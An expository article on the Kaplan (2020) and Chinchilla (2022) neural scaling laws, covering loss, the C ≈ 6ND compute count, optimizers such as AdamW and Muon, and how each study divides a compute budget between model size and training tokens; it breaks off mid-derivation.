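# Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws for language models: what they found, how they divide a compute budget, and what they assume about the optimizer

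## Loss, compute, power laws and optimizers

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that predicts a neural network's performance from its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation, all of which a developer can choose before training. Most work on language models starts from the formulas of two studies. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, concluded from experiments at OpenAI that extra compute should go mainly into a larger model. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Their result is known as Chinchilla, after a model they trained to test it, and it became the standard. Both groups kept the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the network's parameters, nearly constant, and researchers disagree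 about how much that choice limits the results.

### The loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that prediction is −ln p. The model's loss is the average of this number over many tokens of text outside its training data. This average is called cross-entropy, and its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. A lower loss means better predictions.

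A model that spread its probability evenly over that vocabulary would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats. At a loss of 3.0, the geometric average of the probabilities a model gives the correct tokens is e^−3, or 5.0%. At 2.9 it is 5.5%. A fall of 0.1 nats multiplies this average by e^0.1, or about 1.105, whatever the starting loss. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens these factors multiply, so the model with the lower loss assigns the whole passage a probability about 10^43 times higher.

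### Parameters, tokens and compute

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Most of them are entries of weight matrices. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and for a transformer of standard proportions, Kaplan and colleagues give N ≈ 12 × layers × width², so a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.5 billion parameters. Their count leaves out the embedding table, which converts each token into a vector. This omission matters most for small models.

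D is the number of tokens the model trains on. If training makes only one pass over the dataset, D is also the size of the dataset.

C is the training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP). It follows from N and D by a short count. When a token's vector passes through a weight matrix, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about 2N operations per token. The backward pass computes the gradient, which records how the loss would change with each parameter. It needs two matrix products for every one in the forward pass: one gives the gradient for the weights, and the other carries the error signal back to the previous layer. That adds 4N operations per token, and over D tokens the total is

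C ≈ (2N + 4N) × D = 6ND.

The approximation omits the part of attention whose compute grows with context length. As a fraction of the forward pass's 2N, this part is about context length / (12 × width), or 5% for the model above with the 1,024-token context that Kaplan and colleagues used. By the full formula, training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 131 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about two weeks on a machine running at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

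At a fixed C, a developer who doubles N must halve D. A compute-optimal model has the N and D that give the lowest loss for that C. If the best N grows as C^a, the best D must grow as C^(1−a), because their product is C/6. The powers a and 1−a are called the allocation exponents, and the two studies disagreed about their values.

### Power laws

A power law relates the loss L to a measure of scale X (N, D or C) by L = A / X^α, where α is called the loss exponent. Taking logarithms gives log L = log A − α log X, which is a straight line on log-log axes, with slope −α and a height that depends on A. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.076 for N. With that exponent, doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95, and halving the loss takes a model roughly 9,000 times larger.

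Lowering the coefficient A reduces the loss by the same percentage at every scale, whereas the benefit of raising the exponent α grows with scale. Suppose α is 0.1 and an improvement lowers A by 5%. The new line runs parallel to the old one, and the old method needs 1.67 times as much X to match the new one, whatever the value of X. If the improvement instead raises α from 0.10 to 0.11, the lines diverge. The new loss is 7% lower at a thousand times the X where they cross, and 13% lower at a million times. The dispute over optimizers is largely about whether a better optimizer lowers A or raises α.

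A language model's loss can't follow a pure power law all the way to zero, because text is partly unpredictable even for a perfect model. Most later formulas therefore add a constant: L = E + A / X^α, where E is the irreducible loss. On log-log axes, the curve for L then flattens toward E, while a plot of L − E would still be straight. An invented case with E = 2, A = 1 and α = 0.3 shows how much this affects the measured slope.

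| X | Reducible part | Loss | Apparent exponent over the next tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.046 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.013 |

The true exponent of the reducible part is 0.3 in every row. A pure power law fitted to the first two rows would have an exponent of 0.079 and would predict too low a loss beyond them. Exponents from formulas with and without E are therefore not comparable, and an error in E causes an error in the fitted exponent.

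### Training as repeated steps

Training starts from random parameters and improves them in small steps. At each step the program draws a batch of text, computes the average loss on it, and computes the gradient g of that loss. Plain gradient descent then moves all the parameters, written together as θ, a little way against the gradient:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ.

The number η is the learning rate. The loss fluctuates or diverges if η is too large, and the run uses up its tokens before the model has improved much if η is too small. The batch size is the number of tokens in each step, so D equals the batch size times the number of steps. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient but leaves fewer steps for the same D. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for 250,000 steps.

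Developers rarely hold the learning rate η constant. During warmup it rises from near zero, because the first gradients from a randomly initialized network are unreliable. Warmup lasts 3,000 steps in the standard schedule of Kaplan and colleagues. The learning rate then decays, often along half a cosine wave that ends at or near zero. A cosine schedule requires the developer to fix the length of the run in advance. Halfway through, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than it would be at the end of a run planned for that length. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a common alternative, with warmup for 5% of training, a long constant stretch, and a decay over the last 20%.

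Weight decay shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step, which keeps the weights from growing without limit.

### Adam and AdamW

Plain gradient descent applies one learning rate to every parameter, although gradients in different parts of a transformer can differ greatly in size. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization*, rescales each parameter's step separately. It maintains two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

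mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

Both start at zero and are therefore too small at first. Adam corrects this by dividing them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ (here t is a power), which gives m̂ₜ and v̂ₜ. The update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε),

with every operation applied entry by entry. Kingma and Ba suggested β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, so the first average covers roughly the last ten steps and the second roughly the last thousand. Multiplying all the gradients by a constant changes m̂ and √v̂ equally and, apart from the tiny ε, leaves the step as it was. Where a parameter's gradient keeps the same sign and size, the ratio is close to 1 in magnitude and the step is close to η. Where the gradient is mostly noise, positive and negative values cancel in m̂ and the step shrinks.

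AdamW changes how Adam handles weight decay. Programmers had usually implemented decay by adding a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. For plain gradient descent that amounts to the same thing, but Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that for Adam it does not: the penalty's gradient also goes through the division by √v̂, so parameters with large gradients shrink less than the others. Their remedy applies the shrinkage outside that division. In the form now in common use, which Zhao (2026) gives in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the rule is

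θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ) θₜ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε),

where λ sets the strength of the decay. Loshchilov and Hutter reported a 15% relative improvement in test error over Adam with the penalty. Their tests were on image classification, but AdamW went on to become the default for language models, and most scaling studies have used it without comparing alternatives.

The training recipe consists of the architecture, the data mix, the optimizer, the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size and the weight decay. Neither N nor D measures any of these. A fitted scaling law describes runs that use the same recipe, or the same rule for adjusting it.

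### Optimizers that work on whole matrices

Adam treats a weight matrix as a list of unrelated numbers. Accounting for how every pair of entries interacts would require a table with one cell per pair, or 6.5 trillion cells for a single 1,600 × 1,600 matrix. Matrix-preconditioned optimizers use the matrix's row-and-column structure to get some of the benefit of that table with a practical amount of memory and compute.

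*Shampoo: Preconditioned Stochastic Tensor Optimization* (Gupta, Koren and Singer, 2018) introduced Shampoo, an optimizer that accumulates two small matrices from the gradient matrix G. P is the running sum of GGᵀ and describes the rows, and Q is the running sum of GᵀG and describes the columns. Shampoo's update is P^(−1/4) G Q^(−1/4), which approximates methods that correct for the curvature of the loss. For the matrix above, P and Q together hold about 5 million numbers.

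Volkova and colleagues describe SOAP as running Adam in the eigenbasis of Shampoo's preconditioner. SOAP rotates the gradient into the coordinates that P and Q define, rescales each entry as Adam would, and rotates the result back.

Keller Jordan and colleagues published the optimizer Muon in 2024. It starts from the momentum M, a running sum of gradients. This matrix can be factored as M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths of its separate directions. Muon replaces M with an approximation to UVᵀ, so that weak directions receive as large a step as dominant ones. It applies only to the weight matrices of the hidden layers. *NorMuon* (2025) notes that a standard optimizer such as Adam usually updates the embeddings, biases and output layer.

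Muon is closely related to Shampoo. If P and Q contain only the current gradient, Shampoo's formula reduces to exactly UVᵀ, and the documentation of Optax, a software library of optimizers, classes Muon as a variant of Shampoo. Muon has also been used well beyond small experiments. *MeqMuon* (2026) lists Moonlight, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the language models whose developers used it.

The formula C ≈ 6ND leaves out the optimizer's arithmetic. This hardly matters for Adam, which needs only a few operations per parameter per step, while processing a batch of half a million tokens takes millions. Muon's usual five rounds of matrix multiplication add about 1.5% to the compute at that batch size and a width of 1,600, and *Gram Newton-Schulz* warns that the time they take grows rapidly with model size. A comparison at equal C therefore slightly understates the compute Muon uses.

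### Power laws before 2020

Others had found power laws in learning before Kaplan and colleagues did. In the early 1990s, Shun-ichi Amari and colleagues used statistical mechanics to derive that error should fall as a power of the number of training examples, with an exponent of 0.5, 1 or 2 depending on the assumptions. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu tested this on translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks on increasingly large portions of each dataset and searched for the best model size for each portion. Error did follow power laws, but the exponents were mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, below the theoretical values. For word-level language models, the exponent was 0.066.

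Better architectures lowered the loss curves without making them steeper. The same study also compared optimizers, though only on character-level language models and over a 400-fold range of data. Adam reached a loss about 5% lower than plain gradient descent did, with almost the same exponent (0.095 against 0.094). However, the best model size grew faster with data under Adam, with an exponent of 0.92 against 0.78. One comparison on a now outdated kind of network is thin evidence, but it suggests that an optimizer could change the best model size without changing the loss exponent.

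Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, combined model size N and dataset size D in one formula. Its core is the sum of two power laws and a constant, a / D^α + b / N^β + c, the same form that Hoffmann and colleagues later fitted to language models. When fitted to models with up to a sixteenth of the full parameter count, trained on up to an eighth of the data, the formula predicted full-scale error with average relative errors under 5% on an image dataset and a text dataset. Rosenfeld and colleagues held the learning rate and all other hyperparameters fixed so that they could make such predictions without a new search at each scale. Neither they nor Hestness and colleagues fitted error against training compute, which Kaplan and colleagues added as a third variable alongside N and D.

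## Kaplan et al. (2020): spend extra compute mainly on larger models

To measure how loss depends on N, D and C, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The text came from WebText2, a set of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with a score of at least three. The team held back 660 million tokens to measure the loss. A standard run processed 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes over the full dataset.

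### Model size and model shape

N can predict the loss only if models with the same N perform alike. Kaplan and colleagues checked this by holding N fixed while they varied the number of layers, the width, the number of attention heads and the size of the feed-forward blocks. Over a wide range of shapes, the loss changed by only a few percent. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 had a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, although its ratio of width to depth was more than twenty times as large.

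Kaplan et al. (2020) excludes embedding parameters from its model size, N, because models of different depths then fall on a single curve of loss against N. The exceptions are models with fewer than two layers or extreme depth-to-width ratios. When embeddings are counted, each depth follows a separate curve. Leaving them out later turned out to affect how the study divided compute between model size and data.

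The finding that shape matters little applies only to transformers. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones. The models had a somewhat higher loss on books, Wikipedia and general web pages than on WebText2, but the losses on all these sources fell in parallel as N grew.

### One limit at a time

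Each of the study's simplest formulas describes a case where one quantity limits the loss and the others are plentiful. The study measures compute in petaflop-days (PF-days), each equal to 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| Limiting quantity | Runs behind the fit | Loss | Effect of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | Models of many sizes, trained nearly to convergence on all of WebText2 | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | Loss × 0.95 |
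| Dataset size, D | One model of about 700 million parameters, trained on subsets until the test loss stopped falling | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | Loss × 0.94 |
| Compute, C_min | The best model size for each budget, after a correction for batch size | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C_min)^0.050 | Loss × 0.97 |

The first formula predicts a loss of 2.30 nats for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.19 nats for a model twice that size. That reduction raises the average probability of the correct token by about 13%.

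The large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning. None of the formulas includes a term for irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curves must flatten eventually, but they saw no sign of flattening in the range they tested.

### When data runs short

A large model trained repeatedly on a small dataset starts to fit accidents of that dataset, and its loss on new text stops improving. To describe this overfitting, the team needed one formula for N and D together. They wanted it to become the single-variable law for N when data is unlimited, and the one for D when the model is unlimited. They also assumed that overfitting shrinks as 1/D when D is large, as sampling noise would, and admitted that the theoretical support for this was weaker. The fitted result was

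L(N, D) = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103.

In this formula, the penalty for too little data depends only on N^0.74 / D. A model eight times larger therefore needs about five times as much text to avoid a penalty. To keep the penalty below the random variation between runs, about 0.02 nats, D must be at least 5,000 × N^0.74. For a model with a billion parameters, that is 23 billion tokens, or roughly all of WebText2. The formula fitted well except on the smallest dataset, where one pass through the text took only 40 steps.

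L(N, D) gives the loss of a model that has trained for as long as training helps, but it does not account for the compute used. To find the best use of a compute budget, Kaplan and colleagues needed a formula for the loss partway through training, and they first had to adjust for batch size.

### The critical batch size and C_min

Two runs of the same model can reach the same loss in very different numbers of steps if their batch sizes differ. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, had already worked out how steps and batch size trade off. The gradient from a small batch is mostly noise, so doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step. The run then needs about half as many steps and about the same amount of data. Once the batch is very large, the gradient is already almost exact, and doubling the batch again doubles the compute per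 step with almost no extra progress.

The changeover comes roughly where noise and signal are equal. McCandlish and colleagues measured this point with the gradient noise scale, B_noise. In its simplest form, B_noise is the variance of the gradient across single examples, summed over all parameters and divided by the squared length of the average gradient. With batch size B, the best improvement from one step is the best improvement from a noiseless gradient, divided by 1 + B_noise / B.

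Over a whole run, this leads to a relation between the number of steps S and the number of examples E that a model needs to reach a given loss:

(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1.

S_min is the number of steps needed with very large batches, and E_min is the number of examples needed with very small ones. Their ratio, E_min / S_min, is the critical batch size, B_crit. A run at B_crit takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples, a reasonable compromise between training speed and compute. The team tested the theory on eight tasks, from recognizing digits to playing the video game Dota 2, and the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude.

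For language models, Kaplan and colleagues found that B_crit depends on the loss and not directly on the size of the model. Their fit was about 2 × 10⁸ / L^4.8 tokens, which gives roughly 1 million tokens at a loss of 3 and 2.5 million at a loss of 2.5. Because B_crit changes with the loss, they could not simply set the batch size to it in advance. They kept their usual batch of about 524,000 tokens and corrected the results afterwards:

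S_min = S / (1 + B_crit / B)

C_min = C / (1 + B / B_crit).

When a run reaches a loss of 3, B_crit is about twice the batch size used, so S_min is about a third of the steps taken and C_min is about two thirds of the compute used. C_min is an estimate of the least compute that model would have needed to reach that loss. Achieving it would require tiny batches, which make a run very slow, so developers would rarely train this way, but the correction allows runs at different losses to be compared on equal terms.

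### Deriving the allocation

With steps measured this way, the learning curves of models of all sizes followed one formula:

L(N, S_min) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (S_c / S_min)^α_S,

where α_N = 0.077, N_c = 6.5 × 10¹³, α_S = 0.76 and S_c = 2,100. The first term is the loss that a model with N parameters would reach with unlimited training. The second is the excess that remains because training stopped. The team fitted the formula to every point on the learning curves after warmup, including points from the middle of runs, which later drew criticism.

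The best allocation follows from this formula in three steps. The first is to replace steps with compute. The least compute for a given loss is C_min = 6 × N × B_crit × S_min, so

S_min = C_min / (6 × N × B_crit).

With C_min fixed, a larger N lowers the first term of the loss but leaves fewer training steps, which raises the second. The sum is lowest somewhere between a small model trained for many steps and a large one trained for few.

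The second step is to find that minimum by setting the derivative with respect to N to zero. B_crit itself depends on the loss, which looks like a complication, but at the minimum a small change in N leaves the loss unchanged, so B_crit does not change either. What remains is

α_N × (N_c / N)^α_N = α_S × (S_c / S_min)^α_S.

The excess is therefore α_N / α_S, or about 10%, of the loss the model would eventually reach. Because this ratio doesn't depend on the budget or the model size, the best plan at any budget is to stop training while the loss is still about 10% above that eventual value.

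The third step is to ask how N, the batch size and the number of steps grow as the budget grows. Since the ratio of the two terms is fixed, each must fall by 1% for the loss to fall by 1%. The small exponent on N makes its share expensive: N has to grow by about 14%. The number of steps has to grow by only 1.3%. B_crit rises by 4.9%, because a lower loss calls for a larger batch. Multiplying the three increases gives 21% more compute for a loss that is 1% lower, and most of the increase is in N. In general,

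N ∝ C_min^a, where a = (1/α_N) / (1/α_N + 1/α_B + 1/α_S),

and α_B = 0.21 is the constant behind the power of 4.8 in the formula for B_crit. The rounded constants give a = 0.68. Kaplan and colleagues quote 0.71, because they used a slightly higher estimate of the exponent for compute. They also read the best model size for each budget directly from their runs and fitted a line to those sizes, which gave 0.73, the figure that others have usually cited. The corresponding exponents for batch size and steps were 0.24 and 0.03. The number of tokens is the product of the two, so D grows as C_min^0.27.

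The two routes agree fairly well, but both use the same learning curves and batch-size correction, so they are not independent checks. Kaplan et al. also said they were not especially confident in their formula for B_crit at losses far outside the range they measured.

With ten times the compute, the best model has 5.4 times as many parameters and trains on 1.9 times as many tokens. Most of the extra tokens go into batches that are 1.7 times as large, and the number of steps rises by only 7%. The loss falls by 11%. If the same exponents held over a billionfold increase in compute, the model would grow by a factor of nearly 4 million and the data by about 270.

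The tiny growth in steps was appealing in practice because steps have to run one after another, while developers can spread a larger model or batch over more processors. A laboratory with ten times as many processors could, in principle, use them all without training for much longer.

The advice also conflicted with the finding by Hestness and colleagues that the best model size grew slightly more slowly than the dataset. However, they had chosen the best size for each dataset without considering how much compute training would take.

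### The case for stopping early

Kaplan and colleagues argued that larger models learn more from each token, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." In their runs, the largest models needed almost a hundred times less data than the smallest to reach the same loss. A developer who keeps training a small model for the last few percent of improvement spends compute on many steps that each achieve little, and could have trained a larger model with the same compute.

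Kaplan et al. compare two ways of reaching the same loss. Their plan stops training when the loss is still 10% above the value the model would converge to, while normal practice, by their estimate, stops at 2% above. Their plan needs a model 2.7 times larger but only 13% as many steps, and it uses 65% less compute.

By the same formulas, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size reaches the same loss with at most about 20% more training compute. The extra compute can be worthwhile, because a smaller model takes less compute to run once it is in use, and a model 2.2 times the best size needs 45% fewer training steps, so it finishes training sooner if enough processors are available.

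Further from the optimum, making a model too small is worse than making it too large. According to the formula, a model ten times the best size needs a little under three times the compute to reach the target loss, while one less than about 0.29 times the best size can never reach it, however long it trains. This suggests that a developer unsure of the right size should lean toward a larger model. Because the curve is so flat near the optimum, small errors in the measured losses can also shift the apparent best size a long way.

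### A contradiction in the laws

The study's formulas cannot all hold at arbitrarily large compute. If compute-efficient training adds data only as C_min^0.27, and the best possible loss on a dataset of size D falls as D^−0.095, then the loss can fall no faster than about C_min^−0.03. But the fitted law for compute has it falling as C_min^−0.050. At large enough compute, that law therefore predicts a lower loss than the formula for D allows for the amount of text used.

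Overfitting leads to the same conflict. Under L(N, D), D must grow as N^0.74, or C_min^0.54, to limit overfitting, but the recommended allocation increases D only as C_min^0.27. An optimally trained model would eventually have too little data even if it never saw the same text twice.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the crossing occurs at about 10⁴ PF-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. They warned that these numbers could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction, because a slight change in an exponent moves the crossing a long way. The simplest interpretation was that at least one of the laws breaks down at or before that point. More speculatively, they conjectured that the crossing marks where transformers have learned everything they can reliably learn from text. The loss at that point would then be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss of language.

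Later in 2020, much the same team trained transformers on images, video and mathematics problems for *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). The best model size N again grew as a power of compute, with exponents between 0.64 and 0.75, which implied that data should grow only as about N^0.4. Finding similar exponents across such different data suggested that the allocation was a general property of transformers, though a fault in the group's shared methods could also have produced them.

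Henighan and colleagues then returned to the contradiction, using small images. The formula for D gives the loss that a large enough model reaches after as many passes over the data as are useful. A model on its first pass stays above this floor because it has not yet learned all it could from the data it has seen. They noticed that the learning curves of larger models ran closer to the floor. If this continued, a large enough model would learn nearly all it could on the first pass. Making it larger would then no longer speed up learning, and the curve of loss against compute would bend to follow the floor. They called this a plausible hypothesis and did not test it, but they inferred that the best balance between model size and data might eventually change.

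### GPT-3 and its successors

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues described the crossing as many orders of magnitude beyond their experiments. Four months later, OpenAI announced GPT-3, whose training compute was within one order of magnitude of it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which takes about 3,650 PF-days by C = 6ND. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that, based on the scaling study, they had trained "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". Their example was a GPT-3 model with about 3 billion parameters, which was almost ten times larger than RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model from Facebook, although both used about 50 PF-days. They also used the gradient noise scale to choose batch sizes, which reached 3.2 million tokens for the largest model.

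GPT-3 was a good test of the scaling law for compute, but hardly tested how to divide that compute between model size and training text. Brown and colleagues extended the compute trend by two orders of magnitude and saw only small deviations from it. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. Performance kept improving with model size, but because every model was trained on the same amount of text, we can't tell from these runs whether a smaller model trained on more text would have done better than GPT-3 for the same compute.

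Other developers then kept their training data close to 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) attribute this to both Kaplan et al.'s scaling study and the GPT-3 setup. The table below lists the published sizes and token counts of six models, with compute calculated as C = 6ND.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Compute (PF-days) |
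|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 3,650 |
| J1-Jumbo (AI21 Labs) | 178 | 300 | 1.7 | 3,710 |
| PanGu-α (Huawei) | 207 | 42 | 0.2 | 600 |
| Yuan (Inspur) | 245 | 180 | 0.7 | 3,060 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 5,830 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 9,940 |

Some of these models favored size over data even more than Kaplan et al. recommended. Megatron-Turing NLG used 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. Scaling tokens with compute to the power of 0.27 would have meant training it on about 30% more tokens than GPT-3, but it was trained on 10% fewer.

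Copying probably explains part of the pattern. Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021) report in *Jurassic-1* that they took J1-Jumbo's learning rate and batch size from GPT-3's settings for the corresponding model size, and tried to reproduce the structure of GPT-3's training data. They chose 76 layers instead of GPT-3's 96, based on a theory about the best depth for a given number of parameters, but did not report a new calculation of how many tokens to use.

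The developers of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, did make that calculation. They converted their budget of about a million A100 GPU hours to 4,500 PF-days, 23% more than GPT-3 used. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) fitted their own scaling law and found that the loss fell as C^−0.046, close to the original exponent. The fit recommended 392 billion parameters and only 165 billion tokens, which implies that GPT-3 was too small for its compute budget.

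They didn't follow the recommendation. BLOOM had to learn dozens of languages, and the team wanted 300 to 400 billion tokens so that the rarer languages would have enough text. They therefore treated 392 billion parameters as an upper limit and built a model with 176 billion. Le Scao and colleagues later wrote that their fit had reproduced the earlier result because neither fit accounted for the learning-rate schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues published their revised laws while BLOOM was still in training. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that its developers responded by training the large models on another 25 billion tokens of repeated text.

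## Hoffmann et al. (2022): grow parameters and data equally

Hoffmann and colleagues asked the same question as Kaplan and colleagues, and concluded that the best N and D both grow roughly as the square root of compute. Ten times the compute then calls for about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens, compared with Kaplan's 5.4 and 1.9.

### The training runs

The team trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Many share an architecture and differ only in how long they trained. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, count 50 models in the study's list of architectures.

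The training text came from MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news and code. No scaling run used up the collection, so the team used the smoothed training loss as a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text. They counted embedding parameters in N, unlike Kaplan and colleagues. They also counted compute operation by operation instead of using 6ND, but the two counts agreed to within 10% for the model sizes they compared.

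Hoffmann et al. matched the length of each run's learning-rate schedule to the length of the run. The rate fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. In a preliminary test, they tried schedules up to five times longer than the run and found that the final loss was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% too long. They gave Kaplan's use of one schedule for all run lengths as one reason the two papers disagreed.

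They estimated the best allocation in three ways.

### Approach 1: the lowest loss at each budget

For each model size from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, the team trained four models, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. They plotted the loss of every run against the compute it had used so far. A small model's loss falls early and flattens, while a large model's loss falls later and ends lower. The lowest points across all the curves, one for each amount of compute, form their lower envelope.

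The team read the envelope at 1,500 budgets, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. At each budget, they recorded the size N of the model with the lowest loss and the number of tokens D it had processed. They then fitted power laws to these points and found that N and D both grew as C^0.50.

DeepMind estimated that training its model Gopher took 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. For that budget, the fitted lines give 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens. Gopher had four times as many parameters and was trained on a fifth as many tokens.

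All the points on the envelope came from the last 15% of a run, when the learning rate was already low. This supported the decision to match schedules to run lengths. Because the team used only four run lengths at each model size, most of the envelope consists of points from runs that were nearly finished.

### Approach 2: IsoFLOP profiles

The second approach uses only finished runs. The team fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each one. The budget and model size determine the number of training tokens. At 10²¹ FLOP, for example, a model with 1 billion parameters can train on 167 billion tokens, while one with 10 billion parameters can train on 16.7 billion.

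A plot of final loss against model size at one budget is an IsoFLOP profile, and it has the shape of a valley. Models on the left are too small to make good use of so much text, and models on the right have seen too little text for their size. To locate the bottom, the team fitted a parabola to each profile,

L = p (log N)² + q log N + r,

which is lowest at log N = −q / 2p. A line through the nine minima gave an exponent of 0.49 for N and 0.51 for D. For Gopher's budget, Hoffmann and colleagues projected an optimum of 63 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

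The loss usually rises faster on one side of the minimum than on the other, so a real profile is not exactly a parabola. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculated the resulting error in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*. They used noiseless data generated from the published Chinchilla formula, with model sizes ranging from a sixteenth of the best size to 16 times it. The parabola misplaces the optimum by the same few percent at every budget, so the exponent is unaffected. They call Approach 2 perhaps the most widely adopted of the three approaches, and list Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft among its users.

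The team repeated this analysis on two other datasets, with four IsoFLOP profiles each. The exponent for N was 0.50 on C4, a public collection of web text, and 0.53 on code from GitHub. Code is very different from web pages, so the near-equal split was not specific to MassiveText. But both checks used the same methods and largely the same training setup, so they would have shared any fault in them.

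### Approach 3: a formula for the loss

For the third approach, the team took the final losses from the first two sets of runs and fitted one formula to all of them:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

Rosenfeld and colleagues had used this form for smaller models. Hoffmann and colleagues justified it by comparing three predictors. The first gives every possible next token its true probability. Its loss is the irreducible loss E, which the team equated with the entropy of natural text. The second is the best possible transformer with N parameters, which does worse than the first because its size is limited. The third is the model that training actually produces, which does worse than the second because it was trained for a limited number of gradient steps on a limited amount of text.

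If f*, f_N and f_N,D stand for these three predictors, the loss of the trained model is

L(f_N,D) = L(f*) + [L(f_N) − L(f*)] + [L(f_N,D) − L(f_N)].

This is true by definition, since the extra terms cancel. Hoffmann et al. assume that the first bracket depends only on N, the second depends only on D, and both follow power laws.

For the second bracket, the team argued from optimization theory that the term should shrink at the optimizer's convergence rate, the rate at which its remaining error falls as it processes more examples. In the theory they cite, methods that learn from noisy gradients cannot in general converge faster than 1/D^0.5. That rate doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so they let the term depend on D alone. For the first bracket, they cited a theoretical result for two-layer networks, where the error falls as 1/N^0.5. Both fitted exponents were well below 0.5 (α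 was 0.34 and β was 0.28), and Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that future models and training methods should try to raise them.

By this argument, β depends partly on the optimizer, so a better optimizer could make the loss fall faster with data, not just lower it by a fixed proportion. The argument is loose, because the review the paper cites for the convergence rate is about convex optimization, where every local minimum is also a global one, and a transformer's loss is not convex. The paper also doesn't repeat the fit with a different optimizer to test whether β changes.

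The formula is nonlinear, so a program fitting its five constants can settle on a poor solution. To reduce this risk, the team ran the fit from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result. Each run minimized the Huber loss of the differences between the logarithms of predicted and measured loss. The Huber loss grows with the square of a small error but only in proportion to a large one, so a few odd training runs can't dominate the fit. The team set the threshold between small and large errors at 0.001, or about 0.1%. Higher thresholds fitted the small training runs better but predicted the larger held-out runs worse. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) uses the same procedure and describes it as widely used.

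The published result was

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

### The optimum in closed form

With this formula, the best allocation follows from a short calculation. Fixing the compute at C = 6ND means that D = C / 6N, so the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β.

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by N gives the condition for the minimum:

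α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β.

The left side is how much the loss falls when N increases by a small percentage, and the right side is how much it falls when D increases by the same percentage. At a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means 1% fewer tokens, so if the two sides differ, moving compute to the side with the larger reduction lowers the loss.

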